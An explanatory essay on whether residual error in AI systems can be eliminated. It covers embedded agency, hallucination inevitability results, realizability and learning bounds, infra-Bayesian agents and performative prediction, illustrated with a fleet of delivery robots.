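# Can residual error in AI systems be eliminated, or does being part of the world guarantee failure?

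## What residual error and embeddedness mean

Residual error is the error left in an AI system after its builders have made every available improvement in design, data and computing. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can eliminate it. The dispute is partly about what follows from the fact that an AI system is a finite machine inside the world it predicts and acts on. Some people infer that certain errors must survive every improvement. Others hold that engineers can remove any given failure, or make it too rare to matter.

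A delivery robot on a city pavement forecasts where pedestrians and cyclists will be in two seconds and steers for the gaps. Its steering makes people step aside, so the traffic it meets differs slightly from its forecast. It blocks someone's way while it computes, and rain gets into its casing. Forty robots of the same make run the same program in the neighbouring streets, so when this one picks a quiet alley as a short cut, the others probably pick it too, and the alley becomes busy.

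The robot is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the environment it models and acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the open problems that such agents raise, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) list four characteristics. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to the things around it. The robot has no well-defined output channel because its program's decision reaches the streets through the bodies of all forty copies at once.

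A dualistic agent, unlike an embedded one, is an idealised agent that stands outside its environment and exchanges only inputs and outputs with it. Demski and Garrabrant picture a man called Alexei playing a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller and can hold the whole game in his head. His button presses change the game, but he is not embedded in it because the game does not contain him.

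The standard mathematical version of Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. At each turn, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it is uncomputable, unlike the environments it considers.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, describe the difference in terms of capacity. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, engineers can in principle make the agent larger than its environment. They can't do this with an embedded agent, because its world contains it. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which one rule determines each cell's next colour from the cells around it. An agent in that world would be a pattern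 of cells, governed by the same rule as every other cell.

### Where the errors come from

Every error is relative to some standard. Engineers prove or test a system against a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must do. The robot has many failure modes, each a distinct way of going wrong with its own cause.

To find out which mistakes come from embeddedness, we can imagine a second computer outside the street. It has the same chip and program as the first, receives the same camera frames and sends steering commands in the same way, but nothing in the street can touch it. If the outside computer makes the same mistake, being part of the world did not cause it.

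Noise is the easiest case. Some pedestrians turn left or right for no reason that a camera could detect. The error rate of the best possible predictor, given its inputs, is called the Bayes error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of an algorithm that labels photographs of pets with each pet's birthday. It will make errors however advanced it is, because birthdays are close to random. The outside computer would do no better with the same photographs. Bayes error depends on the inputs, so adding the vet's records to the photographs would lower it.

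A system also errs when the truth is missing from its hypothesis class, the set of patterns it can represent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model can't tell them apart and must be wrong at least half the time on this pair. This is a design flaw that the outside computer would share, and letting the model use more of the preceding words fixes it.

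Embeddedness makes the same problem harder. An agent smaller than its world cannot store the world in full detail. This casts doubt on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent can consider. Demski and Garrabrant concede that a small agent might still hold the true physics and starting conditions, yet be able to work out only roughly what follows from them.

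Errors caused by too little data don't depend on embeddedness. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model (a language model after its first stage of training, on raw text) will give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. A reader outside the universe with the same text would be missing the same information.

Too little computing time is a mixed case. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a request to decrypt a message, where the system may have the whole message and still lack the time to break the cipher. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the size of an embedded agent's internal state, which is finite, limits its capacity. So embeddedness guarantees finiteness. But the outside computer has the same chip and would run out of time on the same cipher, so the failure comes from being finite, and a machine can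 be finite without being embedded. The street does add time pressure, because cyclists keep moving while the system computes, whereas the environment in AIXI's turn-by-turn exchange waits for the agent's move.

Hardware faults are the clearest result of embeddedness. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a dualist whose policy stays fixed whatever happens in the environment. Events can inform its choices but cannot change the rule it uses to make them. The robot has no such protection. Heat can flip a bit in its memory, and a fogged lens corrupts every forecast that relies on it. Spare parts help, but they are still vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. For example, three computers might vote on each steering command, but one cold morning could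 drain all three batteries.

Of the five sources, only hardware faults come directly from embeddedness. Noise, missing data, a deficient hypothesis class and a shortage of computing can all arise without it, though an embedded agent is less likely to overcome the last two by growing.

### Four meanings of "eliminate"

People who say that error can or cannot be eliminated may have any of four claims in mind:

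- No error on any input. Every possible input gets an acceptable output.
- Error probability below any chosen level. Name a rate, however small, and some version of the system errs less often than that on inputs drawn from a stated distribution.
- A bounded lifetime failure probability. The chance that the system fails at least once over its whole period of use stays under a stated number.
- Removal of one named failure mode. The robot never again drives into a glass door, whatever else it may do.

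An error floor is a rate above zero that a system's error cannot fall below, however much the system improves. Such a floor would make the claim about error probability false, but the claim can still be true if the system fails on some inputs, as a toy case shows.

Suppose the queries that the robot's depot can receive are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and query *n* turns up with probability 1/2ⁿ. Version *k* of the software answers queries 1 to *k* correctly and gets every later one wrong. Every version therefore fails on infinitely many queries, but version 20 errs with probability only 1/2²⁰, slightly less than one in a million. Later versions can bring the error rate as close to zero as desired, though none reaches it.

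If version 20 answers a million independent queries, the chance of at least one error is about 61%, so a system with a tiny error rate can still have a high probability of failing at least once in its lifetime. A mistake bound differs from both measures because it is a proven upper limit on the total number of errors a learner makes, and it doesn't specify when they will occur.

Removing a named failure mode is largely independent of how often the system fails overall. An ultrasonic sensor may stop a robot from hitting glass doors but do nothing about kerbs. A robot that passes only one glass door a year might meet a strict lifetime failure target even if the fault is never fixed.

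A system can avoid errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer or act instead of risking a mistake. Its coverage is the share of cases it does answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a model that never hallucinates (never states a plausible falsehood) from a database of questions and answers plus a calculator. It would answer the questions in the database, do well-formed sums, and otherwise output "I don't know". If "I don't know" never counts as an error, this system makes no error on any input, but its coverage of the questions people actually ask would be very low.

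Real models trade along the same line. OpenAI compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Abstains | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The more cautious model is two points less accurate and answers about half as many questions, but it gives almost two thirds fewer wrong answers. It is still wrong on more than half of the questions it does answer (26 out of 48), so abstention as practised in 2025 fell far short of the database and calculator. The trade-off is also worse for a robot than for a chatbot, because a robot abstains by stopping, and it may have to stop in the middle of a crossing.

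### Who holds what

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the plainest case that structure guarantees error. They use a diagonal argument, a proof that takes any predictor and constructs an example it gets wrong. They show that for every computable language model, there is some computable set of right answers that the model fails to match on infinitely many inputs. They conclude that real models will always hallucinate if people use them as general problem solvers. The proof doesn't depend on embeddedness, so it would also apply to a computable machine outside the universe.

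Lewandowski and colleagues come closer to an argument from embeddedness. They show that because an embedded agent's capacity is finite, there are sequences of inputs and outputs it cannot produce. They also prove that an agent with a particular goal, roughly behaviour that is complex yet predictable from its own past, must keep learning to do as well as it can. Neither result shows that the robot will fail at its job, since delivering parcels may never require the sequences it cannot produce. Demski and Garrabrant argue, more cautiously, that several theorems guaranteeing good performance no longer apply once the true world lies outside the agent's hypotheses, though the agent may still succeed without that guarantee.

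The claim that being part of the world guarantees failure is easier to find in essays than in theorems. In *Engineered Hallucination*, Newman (2025) argues that even with perfect sensors and unlimited computing, a self-driving car could not step outside its own frame to check itself. He offers no proof, and moderators rejected the essay when he submitted it to the forum LessWrong. *The Reflexive Error Principle* makes the narrower claim that a forecast must be wrong if it reaches its target and the target is both able and disposed to do the opposite.

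Kalai and colleagues explicitly disagree with Xu and colleagues, among others, and hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Much of the disagreement is about how to define a hallucination. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output per input, so answering "I don't know" instead counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid. The database with a calculator therefore hallucinates under Xu and colleagues' definition but not under Kalai and colleagues', and no experiment could settle the difference.

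OpenAI's own summary shows how easily the meanings of residual error can be confused. It says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could determine, but that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain. These claims are compatible, since a system can avoid stating falsehoods without being able to answer every question. The Decoder nevertheless reported the research under the headline *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, which contradicts the claim about abstention.

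A third camp accepts that some error will remain but argues that it need not do harm. OpenAI partly belongs to this camp, since it holds that some questions can't be answered and that a well-behaved model responds that it can't answer them. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that every language model errs on infinitely many inputs in the worst case, but prove that better training data and algorithms can bring the probability of those errors arbitrarily close to zero, much as in the depot example. Strictly speaking, they deny that there is an error floor, even though errors remain. They compare this to information theory, where engineers routinely neglect errors of arbitrarily small probability, and grant that how much such errors matter may depend on the application.

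Their result requires enough good data and a trainer who knows something in advance about how long the inputs tend to be. It also assumes that the real world follows the same distribution as the training data. That assumption may matter little for a chatbot that answers settled questions, but it matters for the delivery robot, which learned from streets without forty robots in them and now drives in streets that its own fleet has changed.

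## An agent smaller than its world

Even if the fleet left the streets unchanged, the delivery robot would face a difficulty that Demski and Garrabrant trace to size. An agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and think through the consequences of every action. If it was unsure which environment it was in, it could keep an exact model of every candidate. They argue that an embedded agent can do none of this, at least not in any straightforward way:

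1. The agent is part of the world.
2. An exact model of the world therefore includes an exact model of the agent.
3. An exact model of the agent takes up as much room as the agent itself, so the agent has no room for it and a model of everything else.
4. The agent's hypotheses are models that it can hold, so the true world is not among them.

If this is right, realizability fails for every embedded agent, and so do the theorems that assume it.

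### Can a part describe the whole?

The weak point is the claim that an exact model takes up as much room as the thing it models. "Write the digit 7 a billion times" is a short, exact description of a very long number. A program can even contain a full description of itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, and the trick behind it also works in English:

> Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

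Anyone who follows the instruction produces the whole text, including the instruction. The text doesn't have to contain an infinite series of smaller copies of itself, because it uses the same phrase once as an instruction and once as the material the instruction acts on.

Demski and Garrabrant use this trick themselves. In one example, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and the universe is a four-line program that runs the agent and pays out the bill the agent chooses. Each program refers to the other's source code by quining. The agent therefore has an exact model of a universe that contains it, so being part of a universe does not by itself prevent an agent from modeling it exactly.

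An agent smaller than its world can hold a complete description of it only if the world is compressible enough. In Conway's Game of Life, one rule and a starting pattern determine the whole future of the grid, and if the starting pattern is regular enough, a description of both could fit in a small corner of the grid. Most patterns aren't that regular, since fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. There are too few short descriptions for each string to have its own. Our world has far more structure than a random string, but nobody knows whether a complete description of it would fit in a robot.

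Storing a description is also much easier than using it. To predict what the street will look like at noon, the robot must run its model on a computer that is itself in the street. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that an embedded agent may need several steps of its environment to complete one step of its own. A step-by-step simulation of the street would also have to include the robot's computer running that simulation, so without some shortcut the prediction for noon would arrive after noon.

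The quine therefore refutes the argument about storage but not a similar argument about computing. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "logical uncertainty" for not knowing what follows from one's own beliefs. This uncertainty undermines Bayesian learning, which gives a hypothesis more weight when it assigned a high probability to what then happened. If the agent can't work out which probabilities the true hypothesis assigns, it can't give that hypothesis the right weight, so having it on the list of candidates may not help.

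Gelb (2025) argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis computationally more complex than itself, a limit she calls irreflexivity. An agent that counts itself as part of its environment therefore cannot model that environment perfectly.

One reader replied that learning doesn't always require the learner to run the true hypothesis. Suppose a hidden function takes a network of points and lines and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But a learner who can choose the network needs only one question to tell which it is. If it submits *n* points with a line between every pair, the answer is *n* under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second.

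Another commenter accepted the example but thought it contrived, because it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the real universe. That seems right for a delivery robot, but it is a judgement about how complicated the universe is, so it would apply equally to a computer of the same size outside the street.

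A more modest alternative is an approximate model. A reader of *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of Demski and Garrabrant's argument, asked whether an agent could predict itself with a low-resolution simulation, as people do when they imagine how a conversation will go. It probably could, and engineers use rough models all the time, but the guarantees that depend on having the exact truth no longer apply.

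### What realizability is worth

Learning theory can quantify this error in simple cases. Suppose a learner must answer a long series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the next pedestrian will turn left. It has a list of *N* hypotheses, each of which answers every question, and it sees the right answer after each attempt.

If one hypothesis on the list is always right, the learner can use the halving algorithm. It follows the majority of the remaining hypotheses, then removes every hypothesis that was wrong. Each mistake means the majority was wrong, so the learner removes at least half of the remaining hypotheses. The true hypothesis always stays, so a learner that starts with *N* hypotheses makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes, as MIT lecture notes prove. With 1,024 hypotheses, it makes at most 10, however many questions it answers.

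If no hypothesis is always right, the halving algorithm may eliminate every hypothesis. The Hedge method instead gives each hypothesis a weight and cuts it by a fixed percentage after each error. For each question, the learner picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copies its answer. With 1,024 hypotheses and 10,000 questions, the standard setting cuts the weight by about 7% per error.

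*Active Learning with Expert Advice* (2013) gives the guarantee for this type of forecaster. Over *T* questions, the forecaster is expected to make at most √((*T*/2) ln *N*) more errors than the best of its *N* hypotheses. For 10,000 questions and 1,024 hypotheses, that limit is about 186. If the best hypothesis errs 5% of the time, it makes 500 errors, so the forecaster is expected to make at most about 686.

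| Questions | Most mistakes if the truth is on the list | Most expected errors if the best hypothesis errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 109 (10.9%) |
| 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 686 (6.9%) |
| 1,000,000 | 10 (0.001%) | 51,862 (5.2%) |

With the truth on the list, the guaranteed error rate goes to zero. Without it, the guaranteed rate goes to 5%.

The 5% error rate comes from one particular list, so it isn't an error floor. Suppose the engineers extend the list to about a million hypotheses, and one of the new ones errs only 1% of the time. Over 10,000 questions, the best hypothesis now makes 400 fewer errors, while making the list a thousand times as long adds only 77 errors to the excess, so the bound drops from 686 to about 363. The learner may also make fewer errors than the bound allows. Embeddedness implies an error floor only if the best hypothesis on every list an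 embedded agent could ever use errs more often than some fixed rate, which the size argument doesn't show.

The learner doesn't need to know in advance whether the truth is on its list. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) describes an algorithm that uses halving until the list is empty and then switches to weights. It keeps the ten-mistake guarantee if the truth is on the list, and otherwise adds only about ten errors to the excess.

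Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, applies the realizable guarantee to a list of every computable environment. It gives each environment μ a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, bounds the method's total expected error in μ over all time by K(μ) ln 2. This bound also limits the sum of the squared differences between predicted and true probabilities. For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, the total error is at most about 693. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that an infinite sum of positive numbers can be finite only if the numbers tend to zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

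The guarantee is limited even when its assumptions hold. It doesn't specify when the errors will come, and Hutter remarks that knowing only that the predictor will make fewer than a million errors is quite useless. In a noisy environment, the number of errors can be infinite, because even a predictor that knows the true probabilities keeps making some wrong guesses. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that Solomonoff's predictor then makes more errors than this informed predictor, but the difference is only on the order of the square root of the informed predictor's total.

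A larger problem is that Solomonoff induction, like AIXI, is uncomputable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that algorithms exist that get closer to the right weights at every step, but *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a close approximation may not keep most of the guarantee.

The proof relies on rare sequences. Suppose the ideal predictor gives some opening sequence a probability of one in a million. An approximation makes bad predictions at 1,000 points along that sequence and matches the ideal everywhere else. Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the gap between two predictors, weights each discrepancy by the probability that the ideal predictor gives to reaching it, so the gap here is at most 0.001. But in an environment that is certain to produce the sequence, the approximation makes all 1,000 bad predictions and accumulates a squared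 error of 500. In general, even when the gap is arbitrarily small, the total error can grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment. This worst case was constructed for the proof and may be rare among approximations that engineers would build, but it rules out any general guarantee that a predictor close to Solomonoff's ideal will make nearly as few errors.

Part of the guarantee holds without realizability. If a prediction that gave probability *p* to the actual outcome is scored as a loss of log₂(1/*p*) bits, a Bayesian who starts with equal trust in 1,024 hypotheses loses at most 10 bits more in total than the best of them. Demski and Garrabrant call this property relative bounded loss and conclude that AIXI can predict about as well as any computable predictor without assuming that the world is computable. But they also note that if none of the agent's hypotheses is true,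 its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its stated probabilities may not match actual frequencies, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify causes. The existing optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability.

Gelb uses coin flips to show that a false hypothesis can be harmless or can cause errors forever. A learner assumes the coin has a fixed bias and estimates it from the flips so far. If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half, which predicts them as well as any fixed bias can. If they instead come in blocks that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), the learner ends each long block by giving a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't appear at all in the next block. If it always bets on the side it thinks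 likelier, it loses roughly the first third of every block. A very short program could predict this sequence perfectly, so the failure comes from a poor choice of hypotheses, not from the learner's size.

### Guarantees from partial hypotheses

The Hedge guarantee covers a learner whose answers don't affect what it sees. Similar results are harder to get for an agent that acts. An agnostic guarantee assumes nothing about the environment and ensures only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in some set. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that such guarantees are usually infeasible in reinforcement learning because the learner would need too much data.

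Vanessa Kosoy and a pseudonymous co-author proposed infra-Bayesianism in 2020, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, to deal with worlds that no hypothesis on the agent's list fully describes. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives an exact probability for everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian one can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. In its simplest form, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, a closed set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members.

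*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot handles them. The robot has only a range of probabilities for how the people in the house will behave, and their behaviour may depend on their earlier dealings with it in ways that are hard to predict.

The agent rates each action by the lowest expected reward that its hypothesis allows, then takes the action with the highest rating. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with something like two slot machines. One pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other between 0.4 and 0.8. The exact probabilities may change every round for unknown reasons. The agent always plays the machine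 with the higher minimum, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. It would do this even if the other machine had paid out more often so far, because its hypothesis allows that machine to drop to 0.3 as soon as the agent switches.

The agent has to learn when it has several partial hypotheses and doesn't know which are true. Let *V* be the highest reward per round that it could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis from the start. Appel and Kosoy define regret over *T* rounds as the amount by which the agent's total reward falls short of *V* × *T*. For problems in which each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints, they prove that regret grows roughly as √*T*, which improves on an earlier bound in Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Regret per round therefore shrinks to zero, so in the long run the agent's average reward is at least about *V*.

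Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent benefits from the one with the highest *V*. If the first slot machine never drops below 0.6, an agent with that hypothesis on its list will learn to exploit it.

This weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, since at least one hypothesis on the list must still be true. The hypothesis "anything may happen" is always true, but its *V* is the worst possible reward, so the guarantee is worthless. A more specific hypothesis can guarantee a higher reward, but it is also more likely to be false. The theorem also guarantees only a level of reward, which may still allow mistakes. If the best achievable worst case on some street includes a collision on 1% of trips, a robot that collides on 1% of its trips forever has no regret.

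The worst-case rule sometimes leads the agent to abstain. Gelb describes a bet on one of two yes-or-no questions, in which a correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so the bet would be favourable if the question were chosen at random, but the person who chooses it knows the answers and can predict the player's replies. The player would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise he is given one he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian player who has no fixed probabilities for how the question is chosen considers the worst case and declines to bet.

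Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it on a bandit with a trap. One of two arms pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better arm also has some chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and prepares for both kinds of world.

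| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most catastrophes without being told how common risky worlds were, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. The experiment tests non-realizability less well than its results suggest, because even the badly misinformed Bayesian agent gave risky worlds a 1% chance. The truth was therefore among its hypotheses, and its prior was at fault. The problems were also tiny, and the infra-Bayesian agent's regret still grew in proportion to time rather than to √*T*, as in the theorems.

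An embedded agent also has to compute its choices. The algorithm that Appel and Kosoy use to prove their bound is not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a learner achieves regret of about √*T* in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The hypotheses in this case are linear constraints on the average outcome of each action. The learner doesn't need to discover every constraint, because it can ignore possibilities that never arise in practice. But they also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them almost certainly doesn't exist. Infra-Bayesianism has so far made the assumption about the world more realistic without making the computation tractable in general.

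### Learning that never stops

According to the big world hypothesis, the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may be unable to learn the best fixed solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one. For example, a robot with too little memory to store a map of a whole city could relearn each district when it arrives there. Earlier work usually studied this by limiting the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues wanted a limit that comes from the agent being part of the world and applies to agents of any size.

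They simulate the agent inside what they call a universal-local environment. It is universal because it can run any algorithm, and local because, as in the Game of Life, the same rule updates every location based on a finite neighbourhood around it. The agent is a finite region of the environment with places for input, internal state and output. They prove that if the internal state depends on the outside only through the input, this setup is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the agent sees only part of its environment. An embedded agent can therefore have well-defined inputs and outputs.

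The proof of their finite-capacity result, Proposition 3, relies on the fact that a system with a finite number of internal states must eventually repeat one. An agent with eight bits of memory has 256 states, so without help from its input it can't produce a pattern that repeats only every 1,000 steps. Two more bits would be enough for that pattern, but any finite memory is too small for some longer pattern.

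To show that such an agent must keep learning, they give it the goal of behaving in ways that are complex yet predictable from its past. They call this interactivity and define it as the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that produces that behaviour when given its past. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its behaviour is simple, and so does one that acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future.

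Nobody can compute these program lengths in general, so the agent uses prediction errors instead. It predicts its own future behaviour with two predictors, one frozen and one that keeps learning. Its score is how much learning reduces the error. According to Theorem 2, an agent that maximises this score is limited by its finite capacity and is suboptimal if it stops learning.

The part about learning follows almost directly from the definition. If the predictor stops learning, it is identical to the frozen one, and the score is zero. If the agent's policy stops changing, its behaviour becomes regular enough for a fixed predictor to predict well, and the score falls. The theorem therefore applies to this objective, not to every task. A robot rewarded for delivering parcels in a district where traffic patterns never change could learn a good fixed policy and then stop learning without losing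 any reward. Lewandowski and colleagues do speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn other behaviours of equal or lower interactivity.

The experiment compared two kinds of neural network as the agent's policy. A deep linear network only multiplies and adds, so it can represent only linear functions, however many layers it has. A ReLU network also sets negative values to zero between layers, which lets it represent far more functions. The agent's only input was its own previous actions. The linear networks sustained their interactivity with a slowly changing wave of actions, and their scores rose with width and, especially, depth. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure.

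ReLU networks can represent more than linear ones, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the collapse. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that unstable training may be part of the reason. Their method plans ten steps ahead through a network of up to four layers, so in training it behaves like a network of up to forty. The test also had no outside environment, so it measured how well each network could keep learning from itself, not how well it would perform in a world too big for it.

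## Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Even in a world simple enough to model exactly, an agent's predictions can be wrong if the world reacts to them. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong, so they can turn left wherever it shows a right turn, no matter how much the mapmaker knows about roads.

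### A lamp that does the opposite

The general version of this problem is a diagonal argument. Take any deterministic program that predicts whether a lamp will be on or off in the next minute, based on the lamp's history. Then build a lamp whose controller contains a copy of that program. Every minute, the controller does three things:

1. It gives the lamp's history to the copy.
2. It reads the copy's prediction.
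3. It switches the lamp to the opposite state.

The copy has the same code and input as the original, so it makes the same prediction. The lamp then does the opposite, so the original is wrong every minute. Improving the program doesn't help if someone also installs the improved version in the lamp. But no single lamp defeats every predictor. A second program could predict this lamp perfectly by running the first program and reversing its answer.

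The argument assumes that the lamp's controller has the prediction before it sets the lamp. Here it gets the prediction by running a copy of the predictor, so it needs the predictor's program and data, and it must be fast enough to finish before the minute starts. If the predictor needs all the available time on the fastest computer, a slower controller can't contradict it this way. The argument also assumes that the controller sets the lamp to the opposite of the prediction. If it set the lamp to the predicted state, the same predictor would be right every minute. A predictor that abstains can't be contradicted, but its coverage on that lamp is zero.

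The lamp needs the predictor's program and data but never touches the predictor, so a computer outside the universe would make the same mistakes if the lamp had a copy of both. Solomonoff induction avoids these mistakes because it is uncomputable, so no computable lamp can run it. A lamp built to defeat an ordinary program is itself computable, and Solomonoff induction would learn to predict it.

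Predictions can also fail this way without anyone intending it. Suppose each of the forty delivery robots predicts whether the alley will be quiet and takes it if so. If they all predict a quiet alley, forty robots arrive and it is busy. If they all predict a busy one, they stay away and it is quiet. Because the robots share a program, the alley turns out the opposite of what they predict, as the lamp does.

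Randomising can reduce the predictor's error rate on yes-or-no guesses to one half, but no lower, when the lamp's controller always has the latest version of the program. Suppose the predictor chooses "on" or "off" by flipping a fair coin, and the controller can't see how the coin lands. The predictor is then right half the time, whatever the lamp does. Favouring one answer would raise the error rate, because the controller could find the bias in the program and set the lamp to the less likely answer. If the controller runs its copy with a coin of its own and reverses the answer, the lamp is on with a probability of one half. A forecast of 50% is then correct, although the predictor's individual guesses are still wrong half the time.

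If two rock-paper-scissors players could each predict the other better than chance, each would use the prediction to win, but they cannot both win. Demski and Garrabrant explain that game theory resolves this contradiction by having each player choose each move with a probability of one third. Both players can then know the exact probabilities and still guess the other's next move wrong two times out of three.

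The robots could randomise too. If each entered the alley with a probability of one quarter, about ten would enter, and a forecast of ten would be right on average.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Public forecasts of human behaviour raise the same problem, and economists discussed it long before there were AI systems. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate back to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, as well as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, responded by using a fixed-point theorem from topology to prove that some forecasts influence the outcome and still match it on average.

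For example, suppose a forecaster publishes the probability *f* that a new café will survive its first year. Lenders and customers react to the forecast, and the true survival rate becomes 0.2 + 0.6*f*. A forecast of 0.2 leads to a survival rate of 0.32, so it is too low. A forecast of 0.9 leads to 0.74, so it is too high. A forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.5, so it is correct even though it affects what happens to the cafés.

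If the outcome rate changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will match the rate it produces. At a forecast of 0, the true rate can't be lower than the forecast, and at a forecast of 1 it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. This is true even if people react against the forecast. For example, if a forecast of *f* led to a survival rate of 0.8 − 0.6*f*, perhaps because optimistic forecasts made owners careless, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

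The forecaster doesn't need to know the formula to approach the right forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when engineers keep retraining a model on data that the previous version influenced. In the café example, a forecaster who starts at 0.2 and always publishes the last observed rate moves to 0.32, 0.392 and 0.435, and each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5. But if the survival rate were 1 − *f*, a forecaster who started at 0.6 would alternate between 0.6 and 0.4 forever, even though 0.5 is right. Perdomo and colleagues derive conditions that determine whether retraining converges. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lists recommender systems and traffic prediction among the settings where this loop arises.

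If the outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no correct forecast. Perdomo points out that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of graduating falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, and that students graduate with a probability of 0.8 if they get help and 0.6 if they don't. Any forecast below 0.7 leads to a probability of 0.8, and any other forecast leads to 0.6, so no forecast matches the outcome it produces.

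Randomising solves this in one sense. If the school's software forecasts 0.69 for half of the students and 0.71 for the other half, chosen at random, the average forecast is 0.70. The first half graduate at a rate of 0.8 and the second at 0.6, so the overall graduation rate is also 0.70. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and the software is calibrated as long as nobody distinguishes between 0.69 and 0.71.

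Perdomo proves that a program can find such forecasts efficiently, no matter how abruptly the outcome reacts to them. For each of *n* cases in turn, the program publishes a forecasting rule, observes the outcome and adjusts the rule. For later cases, it picks one of the *n* earlier rules at random. The bound on the remaining calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so using four times as many cases halves the bound. The theorem assumes that forecasts affect outcomes but not the forecaster's inputs, such as a student's past grades.

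During the adjustment stage, the guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. Suppose the opponent makes the event happen whenever the forecast is 0.5 or lower and prevents it otherwise. The program can alternate between 0.5 and slightly more, so that half of the events happen and its forecasts of about 50% are calibrated. But if you read 0.5 as "no" and anything higher as "yes", every forecast is wrong.

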